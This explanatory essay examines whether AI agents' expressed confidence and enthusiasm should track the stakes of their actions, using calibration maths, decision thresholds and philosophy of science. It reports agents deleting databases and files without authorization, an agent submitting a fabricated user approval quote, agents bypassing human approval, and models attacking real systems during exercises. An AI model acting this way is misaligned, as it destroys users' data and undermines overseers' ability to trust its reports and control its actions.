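# Should an AI agent's expressed enthusiasm and confidence track the stakes of its actions?

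## What confidence, enthusiasm and stakes mean when an AI can act

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by using tools such as a command line, an email account or a database. An agent's mistake can delete its user's files, not just produce a bad paragraph as a chatbot's would. Agents also write to people while they work, to announce what they are about to do, report what they have done and sometimes ask permission. They often do this in an upbeat tone that stays the same whether they are renaming a file or erasing a company's records. Whether the tone should change with the risk depends on how it affects the agent and the person reading. Answering that requires defining some terms, because people mean several different things when they call an agent "confident".

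### How an agent works, and where a user can step in

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy paper from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes an agent's work as a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. Each pass begins with the user's request and whatever the agent has learned so far. The model usually writes some reasoning and then produces a tool call, which is one action through software, such as running a command or sending an email. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the call and returns the result, which the model reads before choosing its next step. In Anthropic's example, an agent is filing receipts from a business trip when the company's system flags a hotel charge as over the nightly limit. The agent doesn't know the limit, so it might stop and ask whether to fetch the expense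 policy before trying again.

Users can intervene at several places in this loop. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes them for the company's coding agent. Before work starts, the user chooses which actions the agent may take without asking. In plan mode, the agent explores and proposes a plan, which the user can approve or change before the agent edits anything. In manual mode, the agent sends an approval request before each file edit or shell command and waits until the user allows the action. The user can also press a key to cancel a running tool call, or restore files afterwards from snapshots the software took. The documentation for OpenAI's *Codex*, a rival coding agent, describes a similar arrangement, with a sandbox that limits what the agent can touch and an approval policy that controls when it must stop and ask.

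Approval requests have become rarer. Since August 2026, most new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have sent tool calls to an automated classifier, which blocks the ones it classes as risky and lets the rest run (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The software resumes asking the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Agents also stop on their own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on half a million completed Claude Code turns and found that 35% of the agent's stops offered the user a choice between approaches and 11% sought approval or confirmation before an action.

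### The test data

Suppose a user tells an agent to "clean up the old test data". The agent finds a database with "test" in its name and no new records for months. It may be a disposable copy that engineers made for trying things out, or it may be the live customer database, which somebody named carelessly years ago. The same command would empty either one. Emptying the copy does what the user asked, and at worst someone spends ten minutes making a new one, but emptying the live database erases the customers' records, which the user never agreed to.

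The example is invented, but its elements are common. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" of a code project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a delete command, though the user may have meant only the local branches. The article also describes a typical honest mistake, in which an agent assumes that a shared resource exists only for testing.

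### Estimate, statement, tone and action

Four things about the agent matter at the moment before the deletion.

The agent's estimated probability is how likely the action is to succeed given the information the agent has, whether or not the agent says so. The word "test" in the name raises this probability, and a login by the billing system last night would lower it. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers approximate it from the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words or from the model's internal activity.

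Expressed confidence is how sure the agent sounds or says it is. "This is the disposable copy" expresses a lot of confidence and "I'm about 60% sure this is the copy" expresses less, but either statement can turn out to be wrong. Expressed enthusiasm, such as "Great, let's get this tidied up!", makes no claim about the database. Behaviour is what the agent does, which here means deleting the database, looking further, or asking.

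Confidence, enthusiasm and stakes can vary independently. "Happy to help! I can't tell yet whether this database is live, so I haven't touched it" is cheerful, unsure and careful. "Deleting 40,000 rows" is flat in tone, but the deletion is reckless if the agent never checked what the rows were.

Enthusiasm also differs from warmth, a friendly and empathetic tone that leads people to infer good intentions. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports that OpenAI added a separate setting for each in December 2025. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes added warmth as sounding more sincere and kind. For its coding agent, OpenAI offers a choice of Friendly, Pragmatic or no personality. So a user can change an agent's tone without giving it any new information about the database. It would take testing to find out whether these settings change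 anything besides tone.

Experiments have begun to distinguish the other three. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models a thousand multiple-choice questions. They recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer, asked in a separate pass how sure it was, and then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. The models tended to abstain when their confidence fell below an implicit threshold. When the researchers adjusted the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B, in the direction associated with high confidence, it abstained less, so the confidence estimate drives behaviour at least in part.

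In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question, rated their confidence, and only later learned that they could withdraw the answer. The ratings predicted whether a model would keep its answer better than they predicted whether the answer was right. Probabilities taken from the model's output mostly showed no such gap. A user who reads "I'm 95% sure" may therefore be learning more about the agent's readiness to go ahead than about whether it is right about the database.

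Models' behaviour also doesn't reliably respond to the penalty for an error. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that they would gain one point for a right answer, get nothing for abstaining, and lose between a tenth of a point and a hundred points for a wrong answer. Neither the models' stated confidence nor their rate of abstaining changed much with the penalty, even when abstaining was plainly the better choice. This is in slight tension with the finding that confidence drives behaviour. The explanation may be that Kumaran and colleagues' models adjusted when the instructions gave a confidence level below which to abstain, while Wang and colleagues' models had to work out that level from the penalty. This is a guess, because the two groups tested mostly different models.

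Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked twelve models to call the direction of a market that nobody could predict. They gave a forecast 6.5% of the time, but 54% of the time when shown a professional-looking panel of indicators. The panel made the models more willing to act but barely changed their stated probabilities. The result is milder than it sounds, since most of those forecasts stayed within 15 points of even odds.

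All of these experiments test question answering, where the worst outcome is a wrong answer. They show that an agent's estimate, its words and its actions need to be measured separately. Because the experiments didn't measure tone, they don't show how cheerfulness affects any of the three.

### Stakes and reversibility

Stakes are how much is lost if the action is wrong, including the work of undoing it. Reversibility is how completely and easily someone can undo it. An action can be partly reversible. If an agent deletes a live database, an engineer can restore it from last night's backup, but the repair takes a weekend and a day of orders is lost.

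Anthropic's auto-mode study used a harm scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file, which the user can fully reverse, scores 0. Deleting rows from a live production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The two versions of the cleanup request therefore fall near opposite ends of the scale, but the agent can't tell them apart from the wording of the command, so it has to find out which environment it is in. Claude Code can restore the files it edited, but it can't take snapshots of remote databases or of anything it has already sent out.

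High stakes and low odds of success are different things. An agent can be 99% likely to have the right database and still risk a terrible loss in the remaining 1% of cases. The safety score in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reflects this by multiplying how often an agent breaks a rule by how severe the breaches are. The researchers leave this score out of their overall reliability average because averaging would hide a catastrophe that followed 99 runs of good behavior.

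Hard-to-reverse actions are rare in ordinary use. Among 998,481 tool calls that Anthropic sampled for its autonomy study, about 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This figure is rough because Claude classified the calls, often with little view of the wider system. Still, if an agent used the same breezy tone for every action, people might not notice for a long time, because more than 99% of the actions appeared reversible.

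### Calibration and discrimination

If an agent states its confidence, that number can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of cases that succeed. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal definition as P(success | stated confidence = p) = p for every value p that the agent uses. For example, 80% of the actions that the agent calls 80% likely to succeed do succeed. Discrimination is how well the number separates the actions that succeed from those that fail.

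Two hypothetical agents each face the same ten cleanup requests. In seven the target is disposable, so deleting it is right, and in three it is still in use. Before acting, each agent states how likely the deletion is to be right.

| Predictions | Outcome of deleting | Agent A's stated confidence | Agent B's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | Right | 70% each time | 99% each time |
| 8 to 10 | Wrong | 70% each time | 90% each time |

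Agent A is perfectly calibrated because it says 70% each time and is right seven times in ten. But its stated confidence doesn't help anyone decide which three databases to leave alone. Lin and colleagues make the same point about any forecaster that always states the average rate of success.

Agent B is badly calibrated, because it says 90% on three occasions and is wrong each time, but its discrimination is perfect. The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, measures how often a success got a higher number than a failure, across all possible pairs of the two. Agent B orders all 21 pairs correctly and scores 1, while Agent A's constant answer scores 0.5, the same as guessing. A user who took Agent B's 90% at face value could lose three live databases. A user who had learned its habits could prevent this by insisting on a check whenever it said less than 95%.

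The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. Agent A gets 0.21 and Agent B gets 0.24, so the agent that can't tell the databases apart scores slightly better. Which agent a user would prefer depends on how they use the stated probabilities.

Real agents show the same split. Across the 15 models Rabanser and colleagues tested, calibration improved noticeably in recent releases, but discrimination improved only on simulated customer service and not on a set of general assistant tasks. The researchers asked each agent to rate itself after it had finished, whereas someone deciding whether to allow a deletion needs that rating before the agent acts.

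When an agent works in steps, its confidence in each tool call isn't enough to determine its confidence in the whole task. Suppose the agent is 90% likely to be in the disposable copy, and the cleanup takes five deletions that are right only if it is in that copy. It should be 90% confident in each deletion. Multiplying the five figures gives 59% for the whole job, but the true chance is still 90%, because the deletions are either all right or all wrong. Lin and colleagues prove with a two-step coin example that multiplying well-calibrated confidences for each step can give a result that is too high or too low.

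### Two suspected effects

Two worries lie behind the complaint that agents are too cheerful for dangerous work. The first is that an upbeat persona, or whatever happens inside the model when it produces one, may make the agent hesitate less, so that it empties a database when a more sober version would have checked again. The second is that the user may take a cheerful, confident message as a sign that all is well and approve the deletion without opening the database.

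The effect on the agent and the effect on the user could each exist without the other. To test the effect on the agent, a researcher keeps the task, tools and permissions fixed, changes the persona or the internal state, and counts pauses and wrong deletions, all without a human reader. To test the effect on the user, the researcher keeps the agent's proposed action fixed, changes only the wording, and records what people check and what they refuse. Both effects are hard to isolate in logs of real sessions, because an agent may sound cheerful when a job is easy, and users may reasonably check less for the same reason.

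If both effects are real, they compound. In an invented example, a sober agent asks before 80% of dangerous deletions and its user catches half of those, so 60% go through. If an upbeat tone lowered the share asked about to 60% and the share of those caught to 30%, 82% would go through. Automated checks change these figures, because a classifier that approves or blocks tool calls leaves fewer requests for the user to approve carelessly. The user still reads the plan at the start and the report at the end, and tone could matter in both.

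## What agents did and said around destructive actions

A destructive action is one that is hard to reverse and that the agent takes without adequate authorization from the user. Several made the news in 2026, often with a line from the agent's apology in the headline. These incidents are weak evidence about whether an upbeat tone makes agents or their users careless, because most of the quoted lines come from after the damage and most of the accounts rely on a single user's report.

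### Three deletions

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for what Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, calls a routine task. The agent tried to fix a mismatch between login credentials by deleting the company's entire database, which took nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, was watching but could not stop it, according to *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), an article from the British accountancy body ICAEW.

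This account comes entirely from Crane, who asked the agent to explain itself and got what he called a written confession. "I decided to do it on my own", the agent wrote, adding that it should have asked first. It described deleting a database volume as "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". Car rental firms lost access to bookings and customer records during a 30-hour outage, and Crane reported that three months of reservations were gone. The company recovered its data two days later, so the deletion was not as irreversible as the agent had written.

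The September 2026 deletion of 48,000 files is documented in more detail, but again by one person, a developer whose Reddit post has since disappeared. The developer was repairing software for analysing historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian report *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer asked Claude Code to copy the relevant files, fix and test the copies, and leave the original working files alone. The first ten of the eleven repair tasks went smoothly. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", a copy of the project for testing fixes.

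Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, explains that the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a replacement that deleted the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk. The new script followed them into the live project. In 103 seconds it deleted 55,550 files, 7,332 from the old mirror and 48,218 of the developer's working files.

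The agent then addressed the developer by name, told him to stop and read, and admitted "I broke something" (English wording from Fadilpašić, 2026, *'I broke something'*). The script had also damaged the project's Git repository, which stores earlier versions of each file. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents, and the developer had no current copy on a remote server. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the version history as unrecoverable. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* presents it as an allegation.

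William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted a year of his constitutional law lecture notes and his whole current syllabus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (November 2026). Claude told him he was right to be angry and wrote, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness." He recovered the files from Dropbox. This is one user's account, which he published as a warning to others.

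### Words before and words after

In these messages the agents are sober and accept blame, so they can change their tone once they know something has gone badly wrong. The accounts mostly leave out what the agents wrote beforehand. Mallett and ICAEW quote nothing that the PocketOS agent wrote before the deletion, and Antipov and InternetUA quote nothing from Claude Code before its script ran. We therefore can't tell from these accounts whether the agents announced their actions cheerfully, flatly or not at all.

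The apologies are also poor evidence of why the agents acted. A language model asked to explain an action writes the explanation from the text in its context, which by then includes the deletion and the user's complaint. In its confession, the PocketOS agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given, and it quoted a rule against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. But the rule, as ICAEW reproduces it, is about Git commands and doesn't mention databases. The rule's purpose may still have covered the deletion, but that wouldn't show that the agent considered the rule at the time and went ahead anyway.

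Some agents stay breezy even after a destructive action. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup, wiped it, and wrote "Sorry, typo". That tone is very light for such a loss and could mislead a user about how urgently to start a recovery, but it can't have caused the deletion because it came afterwards.

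The speed of these actions limits what a user can do once they start. Claude Code's script removed more than 500 files a second. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began rapidly deleting her inbox and continued until she switched off her Mac. If an agent's tone weakens oversight in cases like these, it must do so before the tool call begins, when the user sets permissions or reads the plan. Even then, a record of success may matter more than the wording. After ten smooth tasks, the developer with the mirror had good reason to expect the eleventh to go smoothly too. ICAEW also describes a photographer in Greece whose agent emptied a hard drive while sorting files, and who partly blamed himself for trusting it so much. It is unclear from his account whether the agent's manner contributed to that trust.

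### How often it happens in tests

News reports can't show how often agents take destructive actions, because nobody counts the sessions the reports are drawn from. Developers have begun to measure these actions in system cards, the reports they publish on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released to a small group of partners in April, describes two tests built for this purpose.

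In the first test, the model takes over a task already under way. A second model simulates the results of the tested model's tool calls, so nothing real is at risk. The task is hard to finish without side effects, time is short and there is no human to ask. The model fails if it takes a destructive action beyond its authority. It also fails, as "ineffective", if it refuses before confirming that an obstacle is real, or gives up at the first difficulty without looking for a safe alternative. Without that second criterion, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Mythos Preview took destructive actions 0.3% of the time and was ineffective another 0.5%, which Anthropic calls a significant improvement on all its previous models.

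The scenarios are designed to tempt the model, so 0.3% isn't an estimate for everyday work. The rate in real use could be lower, or it could be higher if models behave better when they recognise a test. In one experiment, external testers asked an unreleased version of Mythos Preview to tell real sessions from imitations, and it was right 78% of the time.

The second test used transcripts of real internal Claude Code sessions in which an agent had done something destructive without explicit permission, such as deleting files, killing jobs or forcing a change through in Git. Anthropic's staff cut each transcript off just before that action, had Mythos Preview and the older Claude Opus 4.6 each produce a next action, and used another model to judge whether it was destructive. Mythos Preview chose destructive actions less often than Opus 4.6, though the size of the gap depended heavily on which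 model's sessions the transcripts came from. Both models chose them less than 50% of the time.

Every one of these transcripts had originally led to a destructive action, yet more than half the time a fresh attempt from the same point went differently. So the earlier text, including its tone, didn't determine what the agent did next, though it may have made a destructive action more or less likely. Rewriting the agent's earlier messages in a cheerful or sober voice would show whether tone had an effect, but Anthropic's test compared models and didn't vary the voice.

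Anthropic also observed a few dozen significant incidents during its own use of Mythos Preview, nearly all with earlier versions. In one, a researcher asked the agent to end an evaluation job that had stopped producing useful results. The agent shut down every similar evaluation on the server, including those of other users, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic calls such actions reckless, meaning the model appears to ignore common-sense or explicit safety constraints. It says it generally doesn't use the label to imply anything about how the model weighed the risk.

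An agent that acts recklessly less often can still cause greater losses. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date and the one likely to pose the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic compares it to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on more dangerous climbs. People give a more capable agent harder work and wider access, and they watch it less. An agent could halve its error rate and still do more damage if its typical action had three times as much at stake.

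Anthropic also checked whether its models disclose their destructive actions. In an automated audit, a judge model scored simulated sessions for reckless tool use and for deception. A high score on both meant that the agent had done something destructive and hadn't fully disclosed it. The final Mythos Preview produced no such sessions. The frank apologies in the news therefore match how this model behaved in tests, although users can't report deletions they never learn of.

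Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September, also covers Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with looser safeguards. In the audit, Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit constraints less than any previously released Claude model. But it was slightly more willing than Claude Opus 5 to bypass the need for human approval and to accept claims of authorization that it couldn't verify, though Mythos 5 had been worse at waiting for approval.

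Anthropic monitored its internal traffic, which included test sessions as well as real work, and found Fable 5.1 getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). At just under one in ten thousand, a company whose agents produced a million completions a day could see almost a hundred cases daily.

In one of those cases, the agent needed the user's explicit approval before deleting a job to free up computing power for an experiment. The user had sent an approval message, but the agent submitted a quotation the user had never written, which included the phrase "Make sure we are deleting right things". The careful wording would have reassured anyone who judged the request by its tone, even though the agent had misstated what the user said.

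### When the agent is wrong about the stakes

A simpler explanation for many of these losses is that the agent was mistaken about what it was deleting. Claude Code treated links to live files as ordinary folders in a disposable copy. The "Sorry, typo" agent mistook a home directory for a backup. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes a third loss to a collision between variables. If an agent has good reason to think it is deleting a temporary copy, a relaxed, confident message is honest. Making it sound more worried would help only if the worry led it to check where the links pointed.

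Failures can also come from lost instructions or misconfigured access rather than from tone or a mistaken target. Yue tested her agent on a small dummy inbox, and later explained that her real inbox was so large that the agent lost her instruction to confirm. According to ICAEW, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had disrupted a cloud cost tool for 13 hours. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, which it said could have caused the same problem with any tool or a manual action.

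Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July 2026 Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of a simulation. If misjudged stakes were the whole explanation, better evidence about the stakes should make an agent stop. Anthropic tested something close to this after the incidents, and by September it had revised its explanation to name two faults. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

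The researchers re-ran three of the incidents from chosen points, in some cases after editing the evidence the model saw. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often, as one would expect if it had originally misjudged what it was authorized to do.

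Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when there were clearer signs that the systems were real, but this didn't meaningfully change what it did. Only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Separate copies of the model, shown the same tool results without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. So the tool results contained the relevant information, but the model in the middle of the task interpreted it in the way that let it continue. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' question-answering tests, raising the penalty for errors barely changed how often models abstained.

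An internal research model fell between the two. It spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real, drew the wrong conclusion, and stopped at once when it discovered the mistake. In most re-runs, however, it carried on. Whether an agent stops in a single incident is therefore weak evidence of how it usually behaves.

These were cybersecurity exercises, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary work, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. But evidence from elsewhere suggests that misjudgement doesn't fully explain destructive actions. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal activity indicated awareness that its destructive actions were transgressive while it was taking them. Training may also encourage such actions. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some computer-use tasks favoured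 attempts in which the model took destructive actions. A model could learn from such tasks to press on past obstacles, regardless of its persona.

Misjudged stakes therefore explain the junctions and the home directory well, but Mythos 5 poorly. Neither explanation requires enthusiasm, though an upbeat state could contribute to both, for instance by making a model quicker to accept whichever interpretation lets it finish the job. None of these experiments varied how upbeat the model was.

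The September review also shows the risk of taking an agent's words at face value. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic now says it drew overly strong conclusions about the model's beliefs from those statements. The same reasoning would have misled one of the company's automated monitors. The model made these confident statements before and during the harmful actions, so they are more relevant to oversight than any apology. They were misleading because of their content, though, and there is no indication that the model was cheerful.

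### What incidents can show about tone

Even if an upbeat tone made destructive actions much more likely, the effect would be hard to see in news stories unless the reader also knew how agents sound when nothing goes wrong. Suppose agents are upbeat in 900,000 of a million sessions and plain in the rest, and one session in ten thousand ends in a destructive action regardless of tone. The agent would be upbeat in 90 of the 100 destructive sessions, and someone who read about all 100 might blame the tone. If an upbeat tone doubled the risk, there would be 180 upbeat cases and still 10 plain ones, so the upbeat share would rise only from 90% to about 95%.

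Uneventful sessions go unreported. The ten successful repairs before the lost mirror became public only because the eleventh task failed. Reporting is also selective about what agents say, because an abject or flippant apology makes a better headline than an error code. Agents may also simply sound more cheerful on easy jobs.

Incidents mainly show what is possible. An agent on a routine task can erase a company's data while the founder watches, and an instruction to leave the original files alone doesn't protect them if the agent misunderstands where they are. Incidents also show which records are missing. To study tone, an investigator needs the message the agent wrote just before the action, the information it had about the target, and comparable sessions that ended well. Companies that already scan their internal sessions for destructive actions have most of this material. They could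 score the tone of the last message before each such action and compare it with the tone in similarly difficult sessions where the agent stopped to check.

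## What should change when the stakes rise

Suppose an agent is about to delete a database that it is 97% sure is a disposable copy, and then learns that a mistake would cost $50,000 instead of $20. It could report lower confidence, act differently, or write about the deletion in a different tone. Saying that confidence should track the stakes could mean any of these. The case for acting differently is the easiest to make because it rests on arithmetic.

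### When asking is worth the cost

An agent about to run a command can go ahead or ask its user first. Let p be the probability that the action is right, L the loss if it is wrong, c the burden of asking (the user's time and the delay), and d the share of wrong actions the user catches on review.

If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks, the cost c is certain, and the errors that the user misses add (1 − d)(1 − p)L on average. Asking is therefore better when

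c + (1 − d)(1 − p)L < (1 − p)L, which simplifies to d(1 − p)L > c.

The left side of the simpler version is the loss that the user's review prevents on average. Solving for p gives a threshold. The agent should act alone only when

p > 1 − c/(dL).

Rules of this kind are decades old. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits Chow's 1970 work with the result that a system does best to answer only when its probability of being right exceeds a threshold that depends on the penalties. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, derive a version for question answering that also penalizes needless refusals. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 100 and a needless refusal loses 2, the model should answer when it is at least 97% sure. If a needless refusal loses 20, 79% is enough.

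In the test-data example, the agent is 97% sure that the database is disposable, a question costs $1 of the user's time, and the user catches 80% of mistakes. At one company, if the database isn't disposable, it is a colleague's scratch data, which would cost $20 to rebuild. The expected loss from deleting it is 60 cents. Asking would reduce that loss by 48 cents but cost $1, so the agent should go ahead. At another company, the database might be the live customer records, and losing them would cost $50,000. The expected loss is now $1,500, and asking would reduce it by $1,200, so the agent should ask. Its confidence is the same in both cases, and if it gives a number, it should say 97% each time.

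The next table adds a middle case and a careless user, who catches only 20% of mistakes.

| Loss if wrong | Threshold if the user catches 80% | Threshold if the user catches 20% | What an agent at 97% should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.9375 | 0.75 | Act, with either user |
| $100 | 0.9875 | 0.95 | Ask the careful user, but not the careless one |
| $50,000 | 0.999975 | 0.9999 | Ask either user |

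Asking the careless user is less useful, so the agent should ask less often. For an agent at 97%, the loss at which asking becomes worthwhile rises from about $42 to about $167. The $100 deletion is no safer, though, so the agent needs a better check than this user, such as reading the login records itself, or a backup, which reduces L. With $50,000 at risk, asking the careless user is still worthwhile, but it leaves $1,200 of the $1,500 expected loss, compared with $300 for the careful user.

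The formula assumes that the user never blocks a good action. If the user refuses a share f of good actions, and each refusal costs G, then asking is worthwhile only when d(1 − p)L exceeds c + fpG. With a $50 loss and the careful user, the review saves $1.20 and costs $1, so the agent should ask. If that user also refuses one good deletion in twenty, at $10 each, the cost of asking rises to about $1.49 and the agent should go ahead without asking.

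The loss L is also larger than it looks to an agent in the middle of a task. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action can limit which corrections remain possible, so L includes everything that follows from that action.

At high stakes, the confidence threshold for acting without asking becomes too strict to verify. A threshold of 0.999975 allows one mistake in 40,000. A tester would need about 120,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an agent errs less often than that. Few agents will have that record for any one kind of deletion, so a one-dollar question before a $50,000 deletion is worth asking almost regardless of how sure the agent is.

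Some designers also don't want to rely on expected loss alone. A one-in-100,000 chance of losing $50,000 has an expected loss of 50 cents, too little to justify asking a question that costs one dollar. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) adds a separate limit on the probability of serious harm, and an action must pass both tests. If the limit for losses above $10,000 were one in a million, the agent would have to stop in this example.

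Besides acting or asking, an agent can refuse an instruction or search for the answer itself. *CATWAY* (2026), a method for robots, compares the expected costs of executing an instruction, asking about it and refusing it. The robot picks the option with the lowest expected cost and asks if there is a tie. With one set of costs, a 6% chance that an otherwise clear instruction is unsafe is enough to make it ask. In the model in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a blocked agent asks at once if a question costs 1.5 units or less, after three failed searches if it costs 8, and after six if it costs 60.

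### What models do with a stated penalty

Models often fail to apply such a rule even when the prompt contains everything they need. Under the scoring that Wang and colleagues used, a model that loses λ points for a wrong answer should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% when the penalty is 1 and 99% when it is 100. The models changed neither their decisions nor their stated confidence as the penalty changed, and the researchers count both as failings. Only the unchanging decisions were a failing, because the penalty is not evidence about whether an answer is right, and an honest forecaster would state the same confidence at any penalty.

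When the researchers applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence themselves, scores improved for all ten models on the hardest set of questions. GPT-5 mini's average rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. Telling the models to use their own confidence when deciding whether to answer had almost no effect. The threshold the researchers applied was right, but the models' stated confidence was too high for it to work well, and at high penalties every model still scored below zero, which is worse than never answering.

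Moon's experiment shows how easy it is to mistake a readiness to stop for sensitivity to stakes. He tested twelve versions of small open models. When he added a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain", the average abstention rate rose from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than a point, when it should have raised it. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt told them how likely the answer was to be right, so that they only had to compare two numbers. An agent that often stops to ask may likewise be responding to an instruction that mentions asking, and may stop just as often when only a scratch file is at stake.

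Larger models do somewhat better, but Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B still gave its own confidence too little weight relative to the threshold it was instructed to use. A one-point rise in confidence offset a rise of only about two-thirds of a point in the threshold.

Greater ability doesn't reliably fix the problem. Lei and colleagues scored 20 recent models on 15,000 questions, each with its own penalty for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61% for the older GPT-5, but its overall score was slightly lower. It declined 62% of the questions it should have declined, while GPT-5 declined 80%.

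These results favour putting the threshold in the software around the agent, though a threshold set for one task may not work for another. Moon adjusted one model signal to match accuracy on one set of trivia questions, then used it on another set. At a 75% threshold, the adjusted signal did worse than offering the models the option to abstain. A threshold that works for file deletions might also fail for database changes until someone rechecks the agent's confidence there.

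### Reporting a probability and vouching for a claim

So far the number has stayed at 97%. But an agent seldom writes only a number, and "I'm confident this is safe" is a different kind of statement from a probability. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether the stakes should affect such statements.

No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. If saying "I'm confident this is safe" counts as accepting a hypothesis in Rudner's sense, an agent needs better evidence to say it about changing what might be a customer database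 than about changing a colleague's scratch data.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that the decision to accept a hypothesis depends on the stakes but denied that scientists should make it. He imagined tests showing that a batch of polio vaccine and a batch of roller-skate bearings are equally likely to be good. A buyer might reasonably take the bearings and refuse the vaccine. The vaccine could also be for children or for pet monkeys, and the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" doesn't specify which. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all can't serve both the physician and the vet. Jeffrey proposed giving both of them the same probability and letting each decide, or else making a separate decision for each use.

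Before deleting something, an agent does better to say "97% likely to be the disposable copy" than "this is safe", because "safe" includes a judgement about how much loss is tolerable. An engineer with a fresh backup and a billing manager without one can both use the 97%, but they would tolerate different losses. A 3% chance of losing $20 is safe enough for most purposes and a 3% chance of losing $50,000 isn't, so an agent can say 97% in both cases and call only one deletion safe without contradicting itself.

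Rudner had anticipated the proposal to report only probabilities. He argued that reporting a probability of 97% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 97%, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. The agent faces a practical version of the problem, because before it arrived at 97% it had to choose which tables to open, how far back to read the logs and when to stop looking.

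Douglas examines choices like these in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. Inductive risk, a term she takes from Carl Hempel, is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas argues that scientists run this risk at every stage, including when they classify their data. Her main example is a 1978 study of liver tumours in rats given dioxin. Pathologists examined the same slides on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumours. On the last occasion, seven experts settled disagreements by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless makes dioxin look safer to regulators, who never see the slides.

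An agent faces borderline evidence too. Suppose a script logs in to the database every night. The agent has to decide whether this counts as use, and its answer will raise or lower the 97%. A user who sees only the final figure won't know that the agent made a judgement. Douglas also argues that scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable results of their errors, because people treat their statements as authoritative. The same could apply to an agent that says "I'm confident this is safe" to a user who is relying on its word without having opened the database.

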